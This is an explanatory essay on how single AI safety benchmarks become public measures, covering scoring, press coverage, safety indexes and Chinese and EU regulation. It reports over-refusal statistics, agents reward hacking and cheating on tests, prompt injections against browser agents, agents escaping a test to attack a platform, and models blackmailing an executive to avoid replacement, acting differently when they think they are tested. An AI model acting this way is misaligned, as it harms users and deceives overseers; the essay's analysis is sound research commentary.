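# Single benchmarks as the public measure of AI safety, and the safety work they crowd out

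## What a safety benchmark measures and what "safe" means

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers run it on different AI systems to compare how they behave when something could go wrong. The result is usually a percentage, such as the share of harmful requests that a model declined. Developers publish these percentages when they release a model, and the press, buyers and regulators sometimes treat one of them as if it described the safety of the whole system. A result used this way is a public measure. Governments and companies have long used other public measures, such as injury rates for refineries, exam results for schools and crash-test stars for cars.

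Results from May 2026 show why relying on a single safety benchmark is open to question. *System Card* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic's report on its tests of Claude Opus 4.8, also gives figures for three other Claude models. When testers sent harmful requests through the programming interface (API), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate of harmless responses of the four, 98.18%, and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest, 97.23%. Anthropic also tested the models as agents, which take actions on a user's behalf. The agents operated a web browser and read pages in which professional attackers had planted instructions. In the models' "thinking" mode and without extra safeguards, the planted instructions worked on Sonnet 4.6 in 50.7% of attempts and on Mythos Preview in 5.9%.

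Whether Sonnet 4.6 is safe depends on how it is used. The browser result matters little to someone who only asks it questions, but it matters a lot to someone who lets it read web pages while logged in to a bank account. The attackers developed their methods against a different model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the browser test may miss weaknesses specific to the other models. Anthropic's protective software also cut the success rates to 23.6% and 2.4%. Later models did better. The Decoder, in *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, reported that no browser attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 across 129 test scenarios in Anthropic's own software.

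One kind of result can still worsen while the other improves. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a harmless-response rate of 94.67% on the API, the lowest of the five recent models compared. On an outside benchmark, the same model was the company's most robust so far against hidden instructions.

### From prompts to a percentage

Making a benchmark starts with writing the tasks, which for a chatbot are mostly prompts. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues combined five existing benchmarks in *HELM Safety* and ran them on 24 language models. One, SimpleSafetyTests, consists of 100 requests that almost anyone would call harmful. Another, XSTest, has 450 prompts, some safe and some unsafe. For an agent, the task is a simulated job with a mailbox, a file system or a web page in which something may go wrong. Testers then run the model on every task, often several times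 because it can respond differently to the same prompt, and record what it does.

A judge, which can be a person, a program or another AI model, then evaluates the result. A program may search the response for typical words of refusal or check whether the agent deleted a certain file. A model used as a judge reads the whole response and compares it with a written definition. Under the definition in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026), an agent behaves unsafely if it breaks typical usage policies, treats data as instructions, or compromises the security, privacy, functionality or integrity of the user's system. By that definition, an agent that writes a password in plain text into an irrelevant file commits a safety violation.

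The choice of judge can change a benchmark's result more than readers might expect. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, reports that 19.6% of attack runs compromised the agent according to a language model judge, but 15.4% according to a simpler rule-based check. When Anthropic replaced its own judge with a newer model before the Opus 4.8 release, the new judge caught moderate violations that the old one may have passed as harmless, and the scores of older models shifted. Some responses are also hard to classify, as when Fable 5.1 declined to name a dose for injecting a drug, then described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading flagged many responses of this kind, including ones that discouraged drug use, though a public health worker might have passed them.

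The last step turns judgments into passes and fails, and counts the passes. In HELM Safety's current release, two AI judges mark each response on a five-point scale. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed those marks and counted a response as a pass only if both judges gave it the top mark. A response with one top mark and one second-best mark fails under this rule but would pass under a slightly looser one. Neither cut-off is wrong, but they produce different pass rates for the same responses.

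Safety scores also depend on the form of the task. Opus 4.8 on the API gave a harmless response 99.05% of the time to single messages about suicide and self-harm that might signal risk. It behaved appropriately throughout only 58% of longer simulated conversations on the same subject, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points.

### What the number stands for

A test's construct is the property it is meant to measure. A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is a construct that nobody can observe directly, so testers use a measurable proxy, such as the share of 400 particular prompts that the model refused. Construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects the construct. Stewart and colleagues adopt a strict account, under which a test is valid only if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A thermometer meets this standard because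 heat makes its liquid rise.

A model's safety score can reflect its lack of ability rather than its tendency to refuse harmful requests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that an old model such as GPT-2 cannot design a weapon, whereas GPT-5's abilities make harmful output of that kind possible. If the judge looks only for dangerous content, a model that is too weak to help will pass.

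The refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines, is the best-known proxy for AI safety. But a request that a model doesn't refuse may still fail to produce a harmful answer. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (*Do AI-for-Science Agents*, 2026) counted explicit refusals with a keyword detector and found that GPT-6-Luna refused 46.0% of direct harmful requests, yet only 2.7% of such requests succeeded. Most of the rest ended in neither a recognizable refusal nor a successful harmful answer.

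A model can achieve a high refusal rate by refusing everything. Over-refusal means declining harmless requests, such as a request to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of refusals in biology, cites an earlier comparison of 32 models in which those that blocked more toxic prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones. *RefusalBench* (2026) therefore scored models on biological research prompts with Youden's J, which here is the share of harmful requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model tested but had a J near zero, meaning it refused harmful and harmless requests at about the same rate. For this reason, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, lists refusal and over-refusal as separate constructs.

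A composite score combines several such results into one number by averaging or weighting them. HELM Safety's headline figure is a composite of its five benchmarks. Suppose one model scores 95% on refusals and 55% on questions about social bias, and another scores 75% on both. Each model averages 75%. As Stewart and colleagues note, a composite may rank overall safety well enough for some purposes, but it cannot show that one model is safer than another in any particular respect.

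Two kinds of attack are common in these tests, and they differ in who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model does what its safeguards should prevent, such as by asking for a deceptive phone script about polling places as part of a novel. In a prompt injection, an outsider attacks the user by hiding instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email with invisible text telling it to forward a month of internal messages. The planted web-page instructions in Anthropic's browser test were prompt injections. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyze a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts at such attacks. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, at least one attack succeeded against each of the 13 models.

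Reward hacking, or cheating, means scoring well on a task by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task, and it can happen without an attacker. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, describes AI agents that were supposed to fix software bugs but instead looked up later versions of the code in the project's history. Developers can report how often a model cheats as a separate safety result. Cheating also distorts other results, because a test full of loopholes no longer measures what its makers intended.

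### Risk in safety engineering

Engineers who work on aircraft or chemical plants do not usually begin with a pass rate. They list the hazards, meaning the ways in which the system could hurt someone, and estimate how likely each is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. Both depend on exposure: how many people meet the hazard, and how often. In its simplest form the calculation is:

*risk = the sum, over all hazards, of exposure × likelihood × severity*

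Here exposure is the number of times the hazard arises, likelihood is the chance of harm each time, and severity is the size of that harm. A frequent small harm and a rare catastrophe can add equally to the total, although most engineers would treat them differently.

A pass rate on fixed prompts does not by itself measure any of the three. It seems closest to likelihood, but a 2% failure rate applies only to the prompts the test's makers chose. The probability of failure in real use can differ, because users ask other things, in other proportions, and some keep trying until something works.

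Yu and colleagues suggest partly correcting for exposure by multiplying the share of a category's requests that a model did not refuse by how common that category is in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Their example uses an older model, Claude 3 Haiku.

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Unrefused requests per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | about 11 |
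| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | about 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |

The last column follows from the formula. For violence and sexual content, Yu and colleagues print different values, about 11,500 and 1,200, which do not match their method. The model failed on sexual content about seven times as often as on self-harm. Once the calculation includes how often people raise each subject, the ratio rises to roughly 800. The column leaves out severity, and one self-harm request that the model fails to refuse could matter more than hundreds about sex.

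Two systems with the same failure rate can also carry very different risks. Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers in distress. In scenarios about suicide attempts, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 both fell below the standard for a good response 12.5% of the time. The researchers estimated that the burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for gpt-5.6-sol, mainly because they assumed that far more teenagers use its platform. These are rough estimates of exposure and don't count actual injuries, but it is hard to dispute that the burden is larger for gpt-5.6-sol.

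A benchmark score doesn't reflect the severity of harms if every task has equal weight. HarmBench, one of the five benchmarks in HELM Safety, has 100 items about reproducing copyrighted text and 56 about chemical or biological harm. In a simple average, reproducing one copyrighted text lowers a model's score as much as helping once with a toxin. The list of hazards is also incomplete, because a benchmark covers only those its makers thought to include.

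Safety engineers also distinguish measures by when they become available. A lagging indicator counts past harm, such as injuries at a refinery in a year, or confirmed cases in which an AI agent sent private data to a stranger. A leading indicator tracks the condition of safeguards before harm happens, such as the number of overdue valve inspections, or the share of agents that run with a working detector for prompt injections. Lagging indicators record real harm, but where disasters are rare they can stay at zero for years while the safeguards decay. Leading indicators give earlier warning if the safeguards they track matter. A benchmark result from before a model's release is closer to a leading indicator, but a narrow one, because Anthropic's harmless-response rates, for example, describe the model before the company adds the finished product's monitoring and filters.

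### Three separate claims

Criticism of safety scores often runs three claims together. Each needs its own evidence, and each can be true without the others.

The claim about use is that people come to treat one number as the measure of a whole system's safety. Anyone can check this by reading headlines, purchasing rules and laws. The claim does not depend on whether the number is accurate, and treating it this way might be justified if the systems that score better also harm fewer people.

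Whether a benchmark score misleads is a question about measurement, and a score can mislead even if only a few engineers see it in a technical appendix. It may have been a poor proxy from the start, or it may have become one after people began to be judged by it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. To find out whether a score misleads, researchers have to compare it with harm in actual use or with an independent measure of the same property.

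Crowding out happens when unmeasured safety work loses effort, money or attention because employers, customers or regulators reward the measured kind. Even an accurate score could have this effect. A team might make its model better at refusing harmful requests but have no time to test its browser agent. But safety work also goes undone because it is expensive, few people know how to do it, or a company wants to release its product early, so a neglected task is weak evidence of crowding out. Stronger evidence would be a record of staff or money moving from that task to the measured one after the score began to be rewarded.

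## How one test result becomes the public measure of AI safety

A safety result is usually shortened several times before the public sees it, and a single percentage is the easiest part to keep. Researchers publish many results at once, with caveats. A press office or reporter chooses one to lead the story, and editors turn it into a ranking of companies. Buyers and politicians then see the ranking, often without the caveats.

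In *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens use the word commensuration for expressing different qualities in a common unit. Resisting a hidden instruction and declining to help with a weapon, for example, are different kinds of behavior. Once both have a percentage, or both go into one index, the difference in kind looks like a difference in amount, and anyone can rank models without knowing much about either behavior.

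*Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by Espeland and Michael Sauder, studies American law schools and their ranking by the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*. Schools that differed very little could be ranked several places apart, and outsiders reacted to the difference in rank. The schools reacted too, for example by moving money into marketing and into scholarships for applicants with high test scores. A number like this seems more certain the further it gets from the people who produced it, because people at each stage draw a conclusion from the evidence and pass on only the conclusion. Espeland and Sauder use an older term for this process, uncertainty absorption.

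The people who pass on a test result have different reasons to simplify it. Researchers want a figure that others can compare with their own. A press officer may have only one sentence to interest a reporter, and a reporter gets a better story from named winners and losers than from 17 tables. A buyer has to justify a choice to colleagues who haven't read the research, and a rank looks impartial. A politician needs something short enough for a speech. The caveats can disappear even if all these people are careful.

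### Gray Swan's tracker in the news

A launch in December 2026 shows most of these steps. The security startup Gray Swan tests AI models and pays outsiders to attack them. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models. The benchmarks cover cheating, prompt injection, help with chemical and biological weapons, sycophancy (flattering the user) and manipulative design ("dark patterns"), among other things. The front page lists each model's results separately, without an overall grade, and the report on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results.

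Most of the coverage began with cheating. TechCrunch interviewed Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter exclusively, and the Ukrainian site InternetUA ran a translation of the resulting article. The translation's headline, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), means "OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents cheat far less than competitors". GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, 62.8%.

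The same article gave the prompt injection results further down, and they ranked the models very differently. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with a 2.3% and a 2.5% chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. A reporter who led with this benchmark could have named Google first in the headline, using data from the same launch.

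Other outlets narrowed the story further. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reported only the cheating benchmark's results. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) introduced the whole tracker as a ranking of how often agents cheat, though he later noted that the leaderboard "flips" on prompt injection. In *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, Fakti.bg promised readers a list of the most honest models. Honesty involves more than not exploiting loopholes, since a model that never cheats on a task could still mislead a user about something else. But Fakti.bg also printed the prompt injection results and said that performance depends on the type of test.

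Recent news explains why cheating led the coverage better than the size of the gap between models does, since the gap on prompt injection was larger. In July 2026, OpenAI agents trying to score well on a cybersecurity test escaped from it and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. TechRadar, InternetUA and Faisal all connected the new results to that incident. "Cheating" also needs less explanation than "indirect prompt injection".

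Gray Swan influenced the choice as well. The front page features three of the 17 benchmarks, including cheating but not prompt injection. The company also offers a press kit for any single benchmark, with a summary, charts and data. These are ordinary ways of helping reporters, but they make it easy to write about one benchmark and leave out the other 16.

All of these outlets gave the same 0.8% figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, but some other details changed in the reporting. Gray Swan defines the cheating rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal reported it as a share of scenarios, but 0.8% of 25 scenarios would be a fifth of one scenario. The same article said Nemotron lost to 94.3% of 15 attempts, when the figure is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have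 only about a 17% chance of success, since 1 − 0.826¹⁵ ≈ 0.943. Reports also disagree on whether 12 benchmarks that Gray Swan made with Nvidia are among the 17 or will be added to them.

Most coverage left out the margin of error. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, whose measured cheating rate was 4.1%. InternetUA and iAfrica, which summarized TechCrunch's report in English, give only the 4.1%. The best Gemini 4 model scored 8.0%, just outside that range, and its rate is also uncertain, so the divide between the two leading companies and their rivals is less clear than the headline implies. Ranking by company also hides large differences between models from the same company. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than the best Gemini 4 model, while Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%.

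### Several cheating rates

Other groups published cheating rates in 2026 that differ from Gray Swan's and from one another. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, gave five models cybersecurity tasks and counted as cheating any action the rules banned or that fell outside the task's scope. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) quoted two of the five rates. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gave all five in the text, but its headline reduced them to whether the models cheated at all.

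The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released the CheatBench benchmark in October. In *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, IT Brew described the model with the lowest cheating rate as the most trustworthy and asked what businesses choosing a model should make of the results. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) repeats a much higher figure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

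| Source of the rate | Setting | Reported rates |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, December | 25 scenarios with ordinary tasks | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, Gemini 4 Neon 8.0% |
| CheatBench, in IT Brew, October | Tasks that allow shortcuts, such as finding an answer key | Claude Opus 5.5 11%, Muse Spark 1.3 39%, Grok 78% |
| UK AI Security Institute, in The Next Web, July | Cybersecurity tasks, 475 runs per model | Claude Mythos Preview 7.8%, GPT-5.4 14.1% |
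| METR, in MIRI, February and March | An early version of one benchmark, MirrorCode | Claude Opus 4.6 about 80% |

Claude Opus 5.5 cheated nearly three times as often on CheatBench as on Gray Swan's test. OpenAI's models took the first four places in Gray Swan's results, but the two best models on CheatBench came from Anthropic and Meta. Part of the difference may be real progress, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra a month after CheatBench appeared. The tests also use different tasks and give models different opportunities to cheat. Mantas Mazeika, who helped build CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit cheating. A buyer's own instructions might therefore matter as much as a difference of a few places in the ranking.

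These rates can all be accurate. A cheating rate measures how often a model cheats on certain tasks under certain instructions, much as a refusal rate measures how often it refuses certain prompts. Readers go wrong when they take "cheats 4.1% of the time" as a fixed trait of the model.

### Indexes that give one number by design

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, picked a number itself, whereas Gray Swan left that to others. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on December 1, the same day Gray Swan launched its tracker, introduced a Safety Index for choosing between models. The index combines five tests: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA, OR-Bench-AA and AA-Safety-Adversarial. The first four come from public evaluations. Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth to test whether models still refuse when a user tries common tricks to get around their refusals.

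The index combines a model's refusal rate with its compliance rate, the share of harmless requests that it answers. Artificial Analysis calls the result a refusal-weighted mean, because refusals count for more. An ordinary weighted mean of this kind has the form

*score = w × refusal rate + (1 − w) × compliance rate, with w greater than one half*

This scoring design penalizes models that refuse everything. If, for illustration, refusing harmful requests counted for 60% of the score and answering harmless ones for 40%, a model that refused everything would score 60. A model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would score 86.

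The index is much narrower than its name suggests. Artificial Analysis published it with a list of risks to businesses, which it developed with Nvidia and Microsoft. The list has five areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human–AI interaction and bias. The index covers parts of cybersecurity and content, and nothing yet from the other three. The company left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy because it depends heavily on context. It also left deception, sycophancy, malicious use of tools by agents and non-consensual sexual imagery for later versions.

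Refusals are a reasonable place to start. Almost everyone agrees that a model should not help someone build a chemical weapon, so its response to such a request is easy to grade. Artificial Analysis states the index's limits and calls the first version a starting point. But its charts plot the "Safety Index" against a model's intelligence, and someone who sees only the chart can't tell that "safety" here means refusing some kinds of request and answering others.

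The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades companies rather than models. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, ranging from whistleblower protection to plans for preventing human extinction. Only four of the indicators are benchmark results, and one of those, HELM Safety, combines five benchmarks. Each expert graded every domain using their own weights, and the institute averaged the grades.

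The July edition gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. These single letters hide large differences between domains. Anthropic received a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for existential safety, which covers its plans for keeping very advanced AI under control. Alibaba Cloud received a C- for current harms and an F for risk assessment.

A letter grade can also exaggerate a small change in score. OpenAI averaged 2.31 points in the 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* and received a C+. In the next edition, in July, it averaged 2.28 and fell to a C, because a C+ starts at 2.3. The institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use since the previous edition, so the drop may not reflect any change in the company's conduct. Espeland and Sauder saw law school rankings exaggerate small changes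 in the same way, since a tiny difference in the underlying score could move a school to another rank.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, reports its results in dollars, which makes the gap between models easy to grasp for people who have never heard of an attack success rate. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an attacker would need to spend $58 to find a jailbreak that reliably works on xAI's Grok 4.5 across chemical, biological, cyber and related threats, and under $300 to find one for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. It warns that this is "not a certificate of safety", since the two models withstood only the attacks that FAR.AI tried.

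Even measures of nearly the same property can give conflicting results. *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), published by F5, a company that sells security products, includes a score for resistance to common jailbreaks and prompt injections. In one update, F5 ranked Grok 4.7 third among all models, with about 93 points out of 100. FAR.AI had found the previous model, Grok 4.5, the easiest of four to jailbreak, and Gray Swan ranked Grok 4.7 second to last for cheating. Grok 4.7 may well have better safeguards than Grok 4.5, and F5 and FAR.AI used different attacks. Still, a business that relied on F5's ranking alone would think much better of Grok than one that read the others.

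### Earlier headlines and what followed

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model whose low cost and strong results made news worldwide. Within days, researchers at the network company Cisco published a safety test of it. They applied an automated jailbreaking method to 50 random prompts from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. All 50 attacks succeeded, and the "100% attack success rate" became the headline.

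In the same test, jailbreaks succeeded on 48 of 50 prompts (96%) against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and on 26% against OpenAI's o1-preview. They succeeded on all 50 against DeepSeek's R1, only two more than against Llama. With a sample this small, 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true rate as low as about 93%, so the test could not show that R1 was less safe than Llama. It did show that both were far easier to jailbreak than o1-preview, but the stories were about DeepSeek.

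Later evidence supported the broad finding. In September 2025 the US government center CAISI reported that a newer version of R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the evaluation to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. His claim goes well beyond what a jailbreak rate can establish, although the evaluation also covered the models' abilities and resistance to prompt injection.

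Another famous percentage comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, a study Anthropic published in June 2025. It tested 16 models from several developers as email agents in a fictional company. The agent learned from the mailbox that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately closed off milder ways for the agent to protect itself, and they reported no evidence of such behavior in real use. In a further experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in under 7% of those where it said it was in a test.

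A rate like this measures how a model reacts to one extreme situation. The chance that someone's assistant will blackmail them also depends on how often such a situation arises. Anthropic made a similar point about the tests that it and OpenAI ran on each other's models in 2025, which used simulated high-stakes settings instead of ordinary use. Some retellings barely made this distinction. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests* said that the models had attempted blackmail and helped plan terror attacks. A March 2026 post on X, reproduced in the article, said that this was the AI its readers use every day.

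Comparing such rates between developers is also risky. In a 2026 study of other simulated failures, Anthropic said its researchers had deliberately searched for striking cases and often tailored the details to the models they were working with. A different model might have a lower rate because nobody had found the version of the scenario that would make it fail. A ranking by company would then partly measure how much effort the researchers had spent on each model.

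METR's time horizon, by contrast, began as a measure of ability. To calculate it, METR records how long skilled people need for a range of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. A horizon of two hours means the model completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, and the rising curve soon became a common illustration of how quickly AI might become dangerous.

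METR's time horizon doesn't measure what a model tends to do or how well its safeguards work. Two models could have the same horizon even if one refuses every harmful request and the other refuses none. The horizon does have some relevance to safety, since a model that can finish long tasks alone could also do more damage alone. But METR has cautioned that it is not how long a model can work unattended, that it may not carry over to messier jobs, and that it is several times shorter when the required success rate is 80% instead of 50%.

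### Whether developers converge on one number

The best evidence shows that AI developers mostly advertise different benchmarks, whereas we might expect them to advertise the same one if a single number dominated AI safety. For *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (2026), Baack, Buschek and Bohacek collected every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks, of which 63.2% were each used by only one developer and 38.5% appeared in only one release. They conclude that developers use benchmarks less as standard measurements than to tell a story of progress.

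The study is limited as evidence about safety. The few benchmarks that many developers shared, such as GPQA Diamond and AIME 2025, test scientific knowledge and mathematics. Baack and colleagues also left out model cards, the longer technical documents where developers put much of their safety information. Their results do show that developers who are free to choose tend to choose different tests. Safety is probably no exception, since a developer has little reason to feature a test on which a competitor does better.

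The press converged more on one measure, at least within a single story, but its agreement on Gray Swan's cheating rate is weaker evidence than it looks. iAfrica credits TechCrunch, and InternetUA carried a translation of TechCrunch's article, so three of the reports go back to one newsroom's decision. Press attention also moved from blackmail rates in 2025 to the UK's cheating rates and FAR.AI's jailbreak prices in July 2026, and then to Gray Swan's cheating rate in December. So far, AI safety has had a series of temporary public measures, each prominent for a few weeks, rather than a lasting one like crash-test stars for cars.

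The indexes could change this. The Future of Life Institute is on the fourth edition of its index, has kept most of the indicators the same, and says *The New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and Reuters were among those that featured the previous edition. Artificial Analysis updates its leaderboard as new models appear. A score that comes out regularly under the same name is easier for a newspaper or a purchasing department to adopt than the result of one experiment.

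There is less evidence about buyers. The publishers of these scores want buyers to read them. Artificial Analysis addresses "users and decision-makers", and Kolter told TechCrunch that a company running an open model for its employees would want to know how it behaves by default. This suggests that there may be demand for a simple measure, but it does not show that anyone has bought or rejected a model because of one. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI proposes that governments could require its minimum standard for safeguards when they buy AI.

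## When a law or regulator adopts one measure

A company that breaks a legal requirement may have to pay a fine or leave the market, whereas it can ignore a newspaper's ranking. A regulator therefore needs a measure that is easy to check, applies equally to every competitor and leaves the company's lawyers little to dispute. A single threshold does this better than an expert's opinion that a system is reasonably safe, because a company can't dispute that a score of 89% is below a 90% threshold.

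Laws use thresholds either as triggers, which determine who has duties, or as pass marks, which count as proof of safety. A company whose model exceeds a trigger must do further safety work, but exceeding it isn't evidence that the model is safe or unsafe. If lawmakers choose a trigger badly, companies with harmless models have to do unnecessary paperwork or a dangerous model escapes scrutiny. If they choose a pass mark badly, a dangerous product can be certified as safe. Developers want to stay below a trigger but above a pass mark. A law can also create a public measure without setting a threshold, as California did by requiring companies that test self-driving cars to report how often the human driver took over.

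### China's pass marks

China sets numerical pass marks for chatbots and other generative AI services. They first appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, turned them into a national standard that took effect on November 1, 2025.

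Companies submit an assessment based on the 2024 document when they register a service with the authorities. According to SESEC, a European project on Chinese standards, the document sets the standard for the security assessment that China's 2023 generative AI rules require. The catalogue entry for *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) lists the new standard as "recommended", so its force probably comes from the registration process it supports. In a note to its English translation, the American research center CSET doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts while its AI companies compete so fiercely.

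The test starts from a list of 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting people to overthrow the state, promoting terrorism and spreading pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. The other 14 include copyright infringement, invasion of privacy and inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine.

A company that assesses itself, as the 2024 document allows, first writes at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. It needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks, and 20 on each of the others. These minimums add up to 1,130, and the company chooses the subjects of the remaining 870. It also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. Some of the questions it should answer are about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model cannot pass by refusing to discuss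 politics.

Testers then draw questions at random and grade the model's unfiltered output. The table shows the 2025 version applied to a hypothetical chatbot.

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Required result | Imaginary chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses free of all 31 risks, judged by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% | 930 of 1,000 (93%) |
| The same, judged by software | The same 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% | 945 of 1,000 (94.5%) |
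| Refusals of questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% | 288 of 300 (96%) |
| Refusals of questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% | 12 of 300 (4%) |

The chatbot passes all four tests. The 2024 version had the same percentages but required separate software checks using keywords and a classification model, which sorts text into categories. The 2025 standard keeps the 90% rule in its main text and moves the two refusal percentages to an appendix of reference methods.

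Passing is fair evidence that a model usually avoids the listed content when someone asks about it directly. The limit on over-refusal penalizes a model that refuses everything, and the samples are large enough to make luck a minor factor. A model that gave acceptable responses to 89% of a 2,000-question bank would have less than a one-in-ten chance of reaching 90% on a random 1,000 of those questions.

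But a chatbot can fail completely on one subject and still pass, because the standard sets no minimum score for each risk. Suppose the company wrote only the required number of questions about promoting terrorism. About 25 would turn up in the sample of 1,000, and about 12 in the sample of 300 that the model should refuse. A chatbot that failed every one and made no other mistakes would pass with about 97.5% on content and 96% on refusals. A chatbot that endangered users' health could pass even more easily, since the refusal questions don't have to cover that risk.

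The percentage is the same for every company, but neither document supplies a common set of questions, so a company with easy questions can get a better result than a competitor with a safer model. The 2025 standard also suggests improving a model with questions known to produce risky answers, then testing it again. This is sensible engineering, but the standard doesn't tell companies to keep those questions out of the final assessment.

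The scores also leave out some of the most serious dangers. The 2024 document included instructions for companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for its use in making malware or biological and chemical weapons, but these were in a chapter that the formal assessment did not cover. The 2025 standard omits them. Both documents do contain many requirements without a pass rate, such as complaint channels, backups and staff to monitor the service. Under the 2024 version, a company that missed a requirement could explain why and describe how it planned to comply, so the pass mark was less strict than it looks.

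### Training compute as a trigger in the EU

In the EU's AI Act, the strictest rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, apply to those with "systemic risk". These are models as capable as the most advanced ones, whose failures could do widespread harm. Under *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

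A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers that can have decimals. Ten thousand chips that each performed a quadrillion operations a second would reach the threshold in about 12 days. For language models, engineers often use the estimate

*training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold.

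Lawmakers chose compute as a proxy for a model's ability. It does not measure safety, since a careful developer and a reckless one can use the same amount. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, calls compute "one of the relevant approximations" and provides for the threshold to change as algorithms and hardware improve. According to *Recital 112*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, compute is also practical because developers reserve it in advance, so they can tell that a model will cross the threshold before it is ready for testing. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this.

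The Commission can override the threshold in both directions. Under Article 52, a developer above the threshold may argue that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk. According to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission's guidelines require this argument to rest on the model's capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It considers factors such as how many people use the model, how independently it acts and which tools it can use. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

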